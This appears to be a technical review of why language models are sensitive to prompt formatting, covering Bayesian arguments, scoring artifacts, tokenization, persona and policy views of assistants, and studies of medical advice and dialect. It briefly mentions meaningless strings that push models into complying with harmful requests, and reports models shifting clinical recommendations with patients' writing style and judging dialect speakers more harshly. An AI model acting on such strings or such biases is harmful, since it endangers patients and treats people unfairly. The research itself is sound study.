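Here π is the prior probability of each task, i is the template, and xⱼ and yⱼ are the input and answer of example j. The template contributes one factor, however long the prompt is. Each of the N examples contributes a factor that divides the odds of the wrong task by a geometric average of 2^KL, where KL is the divergence in bits between the two tasks' examples.

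For a trained model, the bound also includes the term for the model's average distance from the ideal predictor, which adding examples does not necessarily reduce. Under the theorem's assumptions, any sensitivity that remains after many examples must therefore come from the model's errors.

The templates in the theorem are instructions or operators, such as "Please add the two numbers" or a plus sign. A separator could also serve as a template if it were evidence about the task.

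The theorem has one exception, which is a prompt that gives a different wrong instruction with each example, as in "1 − 2 → 3; product(4, 5) → 9". Each instruction then adds new misleading evidence, whereas one wrong instruction repeated throughout counts only once. For such prompts, Tong and colleagues derive a bound that never falls to zero. That permits the sensitivity to persist but doesn't prove that it will, so the evidence for persistence comes from their test with three-digit sums, in which random wrong signs made a Qwen model more sensitive to the sign as examples accumulated. The model hardly responded to a correct plus sign. After fifty sums under three different wrong signs, an ideal predictor would surely conclude that the sign doesn't matter, so the growth looks like misweighting. (The experiment measured gradients, which describe the effect of a tiny change in the model's representation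 of a sign, not of swapping one sign for another.)

The evidence on surface formatting fits the prediction less well. Sclar and colleagues found that spreads persisted at five examples. For LLaMA-2-70B, a quarter of the tasks had spreads of at least 31 points with five examples, compared with 29 points with one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds only when N is large enough and doesn't specify how large. But for sound inference to explain these spreads, the formats would have to be remarkably strong evidence. If the odds start even and each of the five examples favours the right task by 3 to 1, a format must be 243 times as common with the wrong task to make the odds even again. The written instruction had also described the task. Some formats in the search were odd enough for such a ratio, and the examples may have been weaker evidence than this, especially about how reliable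 the source was. Even so, sound inference seems unlikely to explain most of the spread.

A study of more models found that examples do help. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, ranked 50 open models and report that few-shot prompts considerably reduce sensitivity. They don't measure it by accuracy. They split the model's log-odds for the correct answer into contributions from groups of words. For the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner, the contribution of the pair is

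I = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)

where v is the log-odds when only the listed words are visible. Their measure is the average relative change in the larger contributions when the template changes slightly, for example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". In their case studies, 60 to 80% of these contributions changed sign, more than doubled or more than halved even when the answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues treat all such changes as faults. An ideal predictor's contributions would also shift somewhat with the format, however, so their measure can show that sensitivity falls but not how much of it was unsound.

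### Agreement between models

Two ideal predictors trained on the same text would give the same probabilities after every prompt that could occur in it, so they would rank formats in the same order. The models that Sclar and colleagues compared agreed on the better of two formats only 56 to 61% of the time. If the effects of formats are roughly normally distributed, an agreement rate A corresponds to a correlation of sin(π(A − ½)) between the effects in two models, which is 0.18 to 0.34 for these rates.

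Sampling noise lowers agreement even between models with identical preferences, but probably not this far. If the true scores of different formats have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and each measured score has a random error of 1.5 points (about what to expect from 1,000 questions), two models with the same true scores would agree on 76% of pairs.

Differences in training text could explain why LLaMA-2 and Falcon disagree, but they can hardly explain why two sizes of LLaMA-2 agreed only 57% of the time, since both presumably learned from much the same text. The corresponding correlation is about 0.23, so one model's scores account for about 5% of the variation in the other's. The larger model may have learned some real cues that the smaller one missed. But if strong cues in the training text caused most of the variation, both models should have learned them and agreed more often.

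### Common formats and familiar prompts

The idea that common formats work better has a precedent in research on wording. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022), Hila Gonen and colleagues found that prompts with lower perplexity tended to give better results. They suggested writing many paraphrases of a prompt and choosing those with the lowest perplexity. Since text that resembles a model's training data usually has low perplexity, this method roughly selects for familiar prompts.

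The evidence argument supports only part of this. An ideal predictor does best with formats typical of reliable sources, but the most common format could be typical of careless forum posts. A real model may still do worse on rare formats because it has seen too few of them, which is an estimation error rather than sound inference.

Later findings on layout give little support to a simple rule that familiar formats work better. If the rule held, models would agree more on which formats work best than Sclar and colleagues found. Several of the models that Su and colleagues tested did best on MMLU with an exclamation mark between the examples, which is an uncommon separator. Olmo was 50 points more accurate after a blank line than after a single line break, though both are common. A proper test would count how often each format appears in a public training corpus and compare the counts with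 accuracy, keeping the wording fixed.

### Coin tosses and the martingale property

The quality of a model's inference is easier to judge when the ideal forecast is known. Suppose a coin of unknown bias has come up heads 7 times in 10. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads on the next toss is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 2/3. The probability of heads on the toss after that is also 2/3. The forecast will rise to 9/13 if the next toss is heads and fall to 8/13 if it is tails, but the average doesn't move:

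2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3

This is the martingale property. In general, the forecast for the next observation is the same as the forecast for any later one:

p(Z_{n+1} = z | Z₁, …, Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z | Z₁, …, Z_n)

A predictor has this property if it treats the observations as exchangeable, meaning it gives them the same joint probability in any order. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, a predictor that treats an endless series as exchangeable behaves exactly as if it were doing Bayesian inference about something hidden, such as the coin's bias. A model without the property can change its own average forecast by generating imaginary tosses and adding them to its prompt, although the tosses contain no new information.

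In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models. For each of three kinds of data, they gave the models a series of observations, sampled many continuations and checked whether certain averages stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor.

- **Coin tosses.** The chance of heads was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the models saw 50 tosses. Over the next 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 generated tosses, departures were more frequent.
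- **Numbers from a bell curve.** After 100 numbers with a true mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 departed clearly from the range within 50 more. GPT-3.5 departed in other versions of the test.
- **Patients described in words.** Half the patients had a symptom. The disease affected 70% of those with the symptom and 30% of those without it. After 80 patients, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 departed from the range.

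In the coin experiment, Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly each model's uncertainty about the coin's bias shrank as it saw more tosses. The uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and at closer to the Bayesian rate in Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3.

If a model departs from Bayesian behaviour at 1% of steps, the chance of at least one departure rises from 22% over 25 steps to 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short continuations, and they concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

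That conclusion is a little too broad. Any next-token predictor defines a probability for every whole text, and its forecasts are always correct conditional probabilities under that distribution. A violation shows that the distribution isn't exchangeable. In real documents, a row of ones and zeros may be computer code or a pattern that somebody typed, and order matters in both, so an ideal predictor of documents would give both some probability. After 100 random-looking numbers, though, that probability should be small, so a clear drift at that point is more likely to be an error.

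A later paper defends the Bayesian account by a different standard. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the order of examples affects transformers but argue that this is not what log loss measures. A model's average excess loss over a Bayesian predictor is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between their forecasts at each step, and this sum can be small even if order matters. Suppose the ideal forecast is 0.667, and a model gives 0.64 after one ordering of the tosses and 0.70 after another. The two forecasts differ by six points, but each costs less than 0.004 bits. Chlon and colleagues also found that transformers' forecasts were closer to Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies in the data, above all when there was little data. (After three heads in three tosses, the raw frequency of heads is 1 and the Bayesian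 forecast is 4/5.)

Other papers treat the Bayesian account as only approximate. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) relies on Bayesian behaviour, so it filters out generated data that depart from it. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that models can learn to match the ideal predictor in controlled settings, but may go back to memorising their training data as training continues.

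The defence by Chlon and colleagues would also apply to much format sensitivity, since a model can have nearly ideal log loss on average and still give a rare format the wrong weight. The defence is less useful to someone whose prompt is in that format.

### Answers that the scoring misses

A format can change how a model phrases its answer, and automatic scoring may then mark a right answer wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, which differed in wording as well as layout. It first scored the models with the usual methods, which rank the options by probability or extract an answer by fixed rules. It then had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each response matched the correct answer.

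For Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 28 points with the usual scoring and 0.5 with the judge. The order of the models was also more stable with the judge. In the table below, a rank correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order under every template. The last column comes from human readers, who checked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

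| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same human verdict under all templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The usual scoring for MATH already recognised equivalent expressions, which probably explains why the judge made no difference there. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual method compared the probabilities of the options at a single position. If a model is about to write "The answer is B", those probabilities may be a poor guide to its choice. The judge read a full response, so the two methods also tested somewhat different abilities.

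Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of scoring. Their results support this for average accuracy but much less for individual answers. For 48% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Across all six benchmarks, the figure was 27%. Gains on some questions can cancel losses on others, so average accuracy can stay steady even when many answers change.

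Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured how often a scoring program could read models' answers. Mehta took 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks and gave each question to four models five times in each of five "wrappers", for 140,000 responses. One wrapper asked for a bare answer, one for JSON (a strict data format), two for labelled fields, and one for reasoning followed by an answer. The table gives the gap between the best and worst wrapper in accuracy and in the share of readable answers, averaged over the benchmarks.

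| Model | Gap in accuracy | Gap in readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

With JSON, 85.3% of Phi-4's responses began with a code-block marker that the prompt had forbidden. The program could read only 2.8% of the responses, and accuracy was 0.7%. Across all combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper, the correlation between accuracy and the share of responses the program could read was 0.825. After adjusting for all three, Mehta found that a 10-point rise in that share was associated with an 8.2-point rise in accuracy.

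Some of this relationship is built into the scoring, because an unreadable answer counts as wrong. If models got 82% of their readable answers right under every wrapper, accuracy would rise by 8.2 points for every 10-point rise in the share of readable answers. The study also exaggerates the effect of pure formatting, because the wrappers asked for different kinds of output and Mehta cut off every response at 24 tokens, which leaves hardly any room for reasoning. Even so, some wrappers raised accuracy when nearly all the answers were already readable, so scoring wasn't the whole explanation.

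Measured format sensitivity can also include random variation. In 42% of cases, the same prompt produced different answers across Mehta's five runs. If a study samples only one answer per format, this variation could look like an effect of the format.

The same output can be both a scoring failure and an inference from format. In documents where someone asks for JSON, the reply often comes in a code block, so Phi-4's marker may have been a reasonable prediction of what such documents contain, even though it didn't follow the instruction.

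Scoring also affected the results of the older tests. When Sclar and colleagues checked whether the output began with the right answer, the median spread was between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. With probability ranking, it was 7.5 points. Both methods have some of the problems that Hua and colleagues describe, so even the smaller figure may include some scoring error.

### A trailing space or a capital letter

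Tokenization can also make a model sensitive to format, for example to a space at the end of a prompt. Many tokenizers split the text in the first way below if the prompt ends with the colon, and in the second way if it ends with a space. The vertical bars mark token boundaries.

```
Answer|:| Mercury
Answer|:| |Mercury
```

Such tokenizers normally join a space to the word after it, so a token for a single space seldom comes before an ordinary word in training text. If a prompt ends with that token, the model may predict a digit, a symbol or more white space, because those usually follow it.

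A model's prediction after a trailing space can be right for the sequence of tokens but wrong for the text they spell. Suppose that after "Answer:" the model gives " Mercury" a probability of 0.6, and all tokens that begin with a space a total of 0.9. If the prompt already includes the space, the probability of "Mercury" should be 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67 (ignoring other ways to split the word). If the network gives it much less than that, the difference is an effect of tokenization.

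Capitals can have a similar effect, as when LLaMA-3's tokenizer splits "RUNNING" into two tokens. The same edit may also affect models differently. Qin and colleagues mention that "Elements" is two tokens for Llama-2-7B but one for Qwen3-8B. Such differences may help explain why the best formats vary between model families, but they can't explain why the best formats also vary between sizes of LLaMA-2, which share a tokenizer.

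Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared how far different edits moved a model's internal state. In Qwen1.5-4B, on a set of written instructions, typing errors moved it furthest, small formatting errors (such as an extra space, a flipped capital or a stray comma) moved it less, and replacing one to three words with others of similar meaning moved it least. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenization, because a typing error breaks a word into unusual pieces while a synonym leaves most tokens unchanged. But typing errors are also evidence of a careless writer, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. This comparison also didn't measure whether the answers got worse.

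### Steepness

A model might also be sensitive because its output changes steeply with its input, whatever the input means. Liu and Chu examined this in April 2026 by treating the rest of the network as a function of the internal state h at a given layer. For two prompts with states h₀ and h₁, they approximate the function by a straight line near h₀, which gives a limit on the change in the log-probability of the correct answer y:

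|Δ log p(y)| ≤ ‖∇ log p(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The first factor is the steepness, and the second is the distance between the states. In Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, the steepness was highest in the early layers and lower in the later ones, while the distance grew from almost zero to about 70. The limit rose because the states moved apart. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which brought pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers.

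A high limit on how much the answer can change doesn't mean that it changes much, because two states can be far apart in a direction that has almost no effect on y. A next-token predictor's states would also be expected to differ between formats, since it must continue each text in its own layout. And the straight-line approximation is reliable only for states that are close together, which these may not have been.

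Liu and Chu also made the two states identical at one layer, and sensitivity fell. This was almost bound to happen, because the later layers then had more similar inputs. A more useful finding is that, within a model series, models with a higher average limit also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

In nine of the eleven models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the correct option's score, before conversion to a probability, than the question did. This need not affect the models' answers, because a template that invites a one-letter answer may raise the scores of all the letters together and leave their order unchanged.

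### Separating the causes

Measured format sensitivity can be divided into four parts, which researchers have studied very unevenly.

| Part | Meaning | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The change that an ideal predictor would make | Edits to training text change what a cue does, but the size of the ideal change is unknown for real prompts |
| Misweighted evidence | The difference between the model's change and the ideal one | Departures from the ideal for coin tosses and other simple data, but not for formats |
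| Tokenization | The change that comes from how the tokenizer divides the text | Movement of internal states, but not its separate effect on answers |
| Scoring | The change that appears only because of how researchers mark the answers | Direct comparisons of scoring methods, mostly in models with post-training |

If the unevenness of the internal function makes a model respond more to a format than the evidence warrants, the result is misweighting, so the unevenness doesn't need its own row.

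An experiment with artificial documents could measure all four parts together.

1. Write a program that generates questions and answers from several sources, each with known formats and a known rate of errors. The ideal probabilities then follow by calculation.
2. Mix these documents into ordinary text. Train one model on the mixture with a standard tokenizer, and another that reads single characters.
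3. Give both models new questions in two formats, f and g. Score them carefully, accepting a correct answer in any form.
4. Score the standard model again with a usual automatic method.

Let D be the accuracy in format f minus the accuracy in format g. The gap under the usual scoring then splits exactly:

D_usual = D_ideal + (D_character − D_ideal) + (D_standard − D_character) + (D_usual − D_standard)

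The four terms estimate evidence, misweighting, tokenization and scoring, in that order. As an invented example, suppose the gap is 30 points under the usual scoring, 18 under careful scoring, 13 for the character model and 5 for the ideal predictor. Then evidence accounts for 5 points, misweighting for 8, tokenization for 5 and scoring for 12. A term can be negative, for instance if a model underuses a real cue. Training runs produce slightly different models, so the researcher would have to repeat the training several times before trusting the smaller terms.

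A second corpus with the same words but randomly assigned formats would be a useful check. An ideal predictor would show no gap there, so any gap that remains after careful scoring must come from tokenization or the model's errors. Repeating the test with zero to fifty solved examples would show whether the part due to evidence shrinks as the theorem implies, and whether the other parts shrink too.

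## Whether the argument holds for models trained as assistants

The argument that formatting is evidence is about a model that predicts documents. Most people use models that have also had post-training, and they judge those models by their answers. A model could be very good at recognising what kind of document a prompt resembles, and that resemblance could still lead it to give a patient bad advice.

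A post-trained model can be understood as still predicting text, but now the text that a particular character, a helpful assistant, would write. It can also be understood as having become a policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs, in which case only the quality of those outputs counts.

### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the character view for Anthropic, which makes Claude, in *The Persona Selection Model*. In this view, a model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, while it learns to predict text. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They credit the idea to Andreas and janus, among others.

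In the strictest version they discuss, each post-training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. An example with input x and output y gives more weight to the characters who would be likely to write y in reply to x:

p(character | x, y) ∝ p(character) × p(y | character, x)

This helps explain some odd results. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to state that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the 19th century. Models trained to write insecure code gave hostile responses in unrelated conversations, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice, much as a format set by an experimenter is not a sign of the text's source.

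On this account, the model still uses layout to determine whether the Assistant is speaking. Developers mark the turns of a conversation with fixed labels, and nearly all post-training examples have that layout. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a one-line request, without these labels, for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a Jupyter notebook, a type of file for Python code, and wrote the rest of the file. They print only this one example, but they report that post-trained models usually behave much like base models outside the chat layout.

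G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, looked for a similar inference within a single text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct played a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, and answered a question about looking at the stars in each role. G. then measured the model's log loss on the same answers when it was instructed only to be a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, the average loss was two to three times as high as under the original role. The gap had narrowed by the 80th token, as we would expect if the model started by predicting an assistant's words and gradually inferred that another character was speaking.

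However, a model that only picked up the pirate's vocabulary would show a similar decline, and G. calls the Bayesian interpretation speculative. The cues were also words and style, not layout. Another experiment fits the interpretation less well. The model played one character and had to say whether it had written a given text. A Bayesian reasoner might compare how well the text suits that character with how well it suits the actual author. For distinctive characters such as the pirate, this comparison didn't predict the model's answers. Comparing how well the text suits the character with how well it suits the Assistant predicted them much better.

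### What a narrower posterior implies

The character view is a weaker defence of format sensitivity than it first appears, because if post-training has made one reliable character almost certain, layout provides little further evidence about the source.

In the earlier quiz example, answer keys made up 20% of documents, and the chance of a correct answer was 0.580 in Format 2 and 0.816 in Format 1. Let the answer key stand for a reliable assistant, and suppose post-training raises its prior probability to 0.99. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.896 in Format 2 and 0.900 in Format 1. Even a format 15 times as common in forum posts as in answer keys would lower the chance only to 0.847.

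A well-trained assistant should therefore be less sensitive to format than a base model, at least on questions with one right answer. If a post-trained model's scores still vary widely across formats, either the narrowing is incomplete or the sensitivity has some other cause. Researchers have found meaningless strings that make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that models treat these strings as evidence that the Assistant would comply, and suspect that the strings exploit bugs in the underlying model. A colon that sharply lowers a benchmark score could be triggering a similar bug. This makes the character view hard to test with formatting, because it is compatible with both sensible and senseless effects.

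### A policy judged by its answers

Reinforcement learning rewards answers, not predictions. In a common version, developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, called the reference model. If r is the reward for answer y to prompt z, and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

π(y | z) ∝ π_ref(y | z) × e^(r(z, y)/β)

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward in place of the evidence. So in this ideal case, training by reward amounts to a kind of conditioning.

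If the reward doesn't depend on format, the formula multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer over a wrong one by a factor that depends only on the answers' rewards, so the factor is the same in every format. In the quiz example, the chances of a correct answer are 0.816 in Format 1 and 0.580 in Format 2, or odds of 4.4 to 1 and 1.4 to 1. If the reward multiplies both odds by 20, the chances become 98.9% and 96.5%. The ratio between the odds is unchanged, but the gap in probability falls from 24 percentage points to 2.4. The original gap would remain almost intact on questions where right and wrong answers get nearly the same reward, perhaps because the graders can't tell them apart.

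The penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, whether good or bad, so the formula doesn't imply that the remaining sensitivity to format is desirable. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the answer with the highest reward, and format would matter only if it changed which answer that was.

Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly raised the probability of certain openings, which suggests that much of the base model survives. But a test by Marks and colleagues suggests that post-training also changes predictions outside the Assistant's own turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was tossing a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a request to help poison a city's water. When the model completed the message, the coin selected the puzzle 88% of the time and the poisoning request 1% of the time. Over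 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave each side about 50%. A model that faithfully predicts users' messages should not favor the coin result that selects the more pleasant task. Marks and colleagues consider the view that fine-tuning is just conditioning somewhat too strong for the evidence.

### Predicting and answering

To minimize log loss, a predictor should condition on form whenever form carries information about the continuation. An assistant should answer differently because of form only if form also bears on which answer is best for the person asking.

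Let w stand for whatever matters about that person's situation, such as their symptoms or how much they already know, and let u(y, w) measure how good answer y would be for them. With C for the words and F for the form, the best answer is the y that maximises

Σ_w p(w | C, F) × u(y, w)

Form matters here only as evidence about w. "Mercury" is the best answer to the planets question for anyone who asks it, so even a format that identifies the source perfectly can't justify a different answer. But if a question about what inflation is comes spelled the way a young child would spell it, the spelling is evidence that a short, simple explanation would be better.

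An assistant may therefore use formatting as evidence, but the way similar documents usually continue is no longer a sufficient reason for an answer, because it only supports a prediction about the text. Formatting can justify advice only if it indicates something about what the reader needs.

### Typos, spaces and tone in patients' messages

Medical advice is a good test because a patient's writing style can reveal something about them without changing the treatment they need. In *The Medium Is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages while trying to keep the clinical facts the same. For example, they added typing errors or extra white space, or made the tone more uncertain or colourful. Four models, including GPT-4, then judged whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician or have a test or referral. After the changes, the models recommended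 managing at home roughly 7 to 9% more often.

Of these changes, extra white space is the clearest case of surface formatting. An ideal predictor might respond to it, for instance if untidy messages tended to receive more casual replies in the training text, but it doesn't change whether the patient needs an appointment.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives some evidence in the other direction, citing an earlier study in which GPT-4's score on clinical questions stayed the same when the questions contained three character-level errors. That study scored answers to set questions, so it may be weak evidence about advice to a patient whose own message contains such errors.

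*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when a patient's gender or style of language changed and the clinical content stayed consistent. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, made a similar comparison with 6,232 versions of clinical cases and ten physicians. They used GPT-4o to swap or remove signs of the patient's gender, or to make the patient sound more colourful or more uncertain. For each case, they took the majority view of three physicians who had read the original as the correct answer. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

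On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the tone became colourful, its accuracy fell by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 15.9 points. A rewrite might have changed the clinical picture by accident, so Gourabathina and colleagues did a second analysis of only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after rewriting. The table gives the change in accuracy on those cases, in percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of rewrite.

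| Who judged the cases | Overall | See a clinician | Manage at home | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −0.2 | −3.7 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −2.5 | −4.6 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −6.0 | −2.2 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −16.3 | −6.9 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −12.5 | −0.7 | −19.5 |

The physicians' stability in this table means little, because Gourabathina and colleagues selected the cases for that stability. The models' losses are more informative, because the selection suggests that the right advice hadn't changed. It doesn't guarantee this, and Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that two versions of a case can lead to the same yes-or-no recommendation without being clinically equivalent. MedGemma's small losses aren't a sign of quality, because it had the lowest accuracy on the original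 cases.

The direction of the errors also differs between the two studies by Gourabathina's group. In the 2025 study, altered messages led to more advice to stay at home. In the 2026 study, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. The studies used different models and cases, so their results don't contradict each other, but they make it harder to believe that models share one sound way of inferring medical need from style. All five models in the 2026 study came out in 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

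### Dialect and the character of the writer

In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied dialect, where form is strong evidence about the writer. They paired social media posts in African American English with Standard American English versions that had the same meaning. A pair might be "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real". They then asked models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to judge the writer of each text.

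The models tended to assign less prestigious jobs to writers of African American English. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was an unrelated text by the defendant, they chose conviction 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for Standard American English. When the defendant had committed murder and could be sentenced to life imprisonment or death, they chose death 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. Training on human feedback had made the models more positive about African Americans when a prompt mentioned them openly, but it hadn't removed the negative associations with the dialect.

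(These were forced choices with almost nothing to go on, so the percentages don't predict what a model would do with a full case file. Dialect is also a matter of words and grammar more than formatting.)

Some of this may be accurate as prediction, because people express prejudice in the text that models learn from, and a model that reproduces it may have a lower log loss. But whether a defendant is guilty depends on what the defendant did, and the dialect of an unrelated post is no evidence of that. Predicting prejudiced text more accurately therefore doesn't make a model better at judging guilt.

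### Adapting to the reader

A defender of conditioning on form can reply that people don't want an assistant to ignore form altogether. Someone who writes in Spanish usually wants a reply in Spanish. A hurried one-line question may call for a short answer, and a formal letter for a formal one. If an assistant answered a child and a cardiologist in the same words, the answer would suit at least one of them less well.

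An assistant can reasonably let the form of a message affect the manner of its answer but not the substance. It can adapt the language, length, vocabulary and layout fairly freely, as long as the facts, the diagnosis and the recommended action stay the same. Manner and substance aren't always separate, since a shorter answer may leave out a warning, so the answer has to keep whatever the reader needs to act.

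Even the substance of an answer should sometimes depend on how the question is written. If a patient who normally writes clearly suddenly sends garbled sentences, the garbling could be a symptom, and a doctor would be right to react. A rule that typing errors must never affect medical advice would therefore be too strict. Gourabathina and colleagues instead test whether models change their recommendations when physicians do not. This works for tone and spacing, where physicians have relevant expertise and little reason to be misled, but less well for dialect, because experts may share the prejudice against certain dialects.

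Another possible test is whether the assistant could honestly give the user its reason. A patient could accept being told to see someone today because their sentences have become confused, but not being told they can stay at home because they typed two spaces after each full stop. This test wouldn't detect a hidden influence, which requires paired prompts like those in the experiments, but it helps to decide which detected influences are faults.

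### Training a model to ignore phrasing

Developers could try to train away the unwanted sensitivity. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), attempts this on the same scale as the work by Sadrieh and Štefánik, and its prompts also vary in more than formatting.

Sadrieh argues that the usual comparison between the best and worst prompt misses much of the problem. Suppose one template gets the first half of a set of questions right and another gets the second half right. Both score 50%, so the spread is zero, yet every single answer depends on the template. Sadrieh measured the share of variation that a fixed ranking of templates can't explain:

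1 − (gap between best and worst template over the whole dataset) / (average gap on a single question)

The share is 100% in this example and averaged 54% in the tests, so much of the sensitivity comes from how a template interacts with a particular question.

Training computes a gradient for each template, which indicates how to change every weight to improve the answers under that template. An ordinary average of these gradients lets the conflicting changes that Sadrieh and Štefánik found cancel out. Prompt-TIES, one of the thesis's two new methods, combines the gradients as follows.

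1. For each template, set the smallest 20% of the gradient's values to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the values from all templates and keep the sign of the total.
3. Average only the values that have this sign.

If three templates give a weight the values 3, 2 and −4, the total is positive, so the method averages only the positive values, 3 and 2, to get 2.5. The ordinary average would be 0.33. The other method, Prompt-DARE, drops random values in the first step instead of the smallest ones.

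Both methods roughly halved the variation in the score for a single question on the two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. Sadrieh counted only questions that a model could answer under at least one template, because a model that is always wrong is perfectly consistent. Accuracy fell somewhat on the Llama model but not on the Qwen model. On two models with 8 billion weights, the advantage disappeared. Sadrieh trained those models with LoRA instead of changing all their weights, so it isn't clear whether their size or the type of training was responsible. Their scores also varied much less to begin with.

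More consistent answers weren't always correct. Sadrieh examined six questions on which an ordinarily trained Llama-3.2-1B had been especially erratic. After Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way under every template, but one of those four answers was wrong. Because the questions were chosen for their erratic answers, any second model would probably look steadier on them, so the comparison can illustrate the effect of Prompt-TIES but not measure it.

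Sadrieh also tested a method for making a model's internal states more alike for different phrasings of the same question. Applied at the end of the prompt, it made the states much more alike in both small models, but the models' answers became neither more accurate nor more consistent, so similar internal states evidently don't guarantee similar behaviour.

Training a model for counterfactual invariance requires a person to decide in advance which differences it should ignore. Sadrieh removed templates that turned a question into a different kind of task, and in the main comparison trained only on templates with the same expected response. The model therefore saw few cases in which changing the prompt should change the answer, and had little chance to learn which changes matter.

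The tests consist mostly of classification and short answers, which can't show whether a model has lost the ability to adapt its tone or level of detail. The risk of this loss probably depends on the training method. Combining gradients still trains the model towards whatever response each template calls for. A penalty on any difference between outputs, which Sadrieh also tried, discourages differences in both manner and substance. Used on patients' messages, it could teach a model to give a frightened patient the same advice as a calm one, but also to word it the same way.

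A more selective penalty would apply only to the recommendation, such as whether to see a doctor, and leave the explanation free to vary. The training set would also need messages whose form is a symptom, paired with advice that takes it into account. Sadrieh's experiments didn't include patients' messages or typing errors, so they don't show whether invariance training would correct the medical results.
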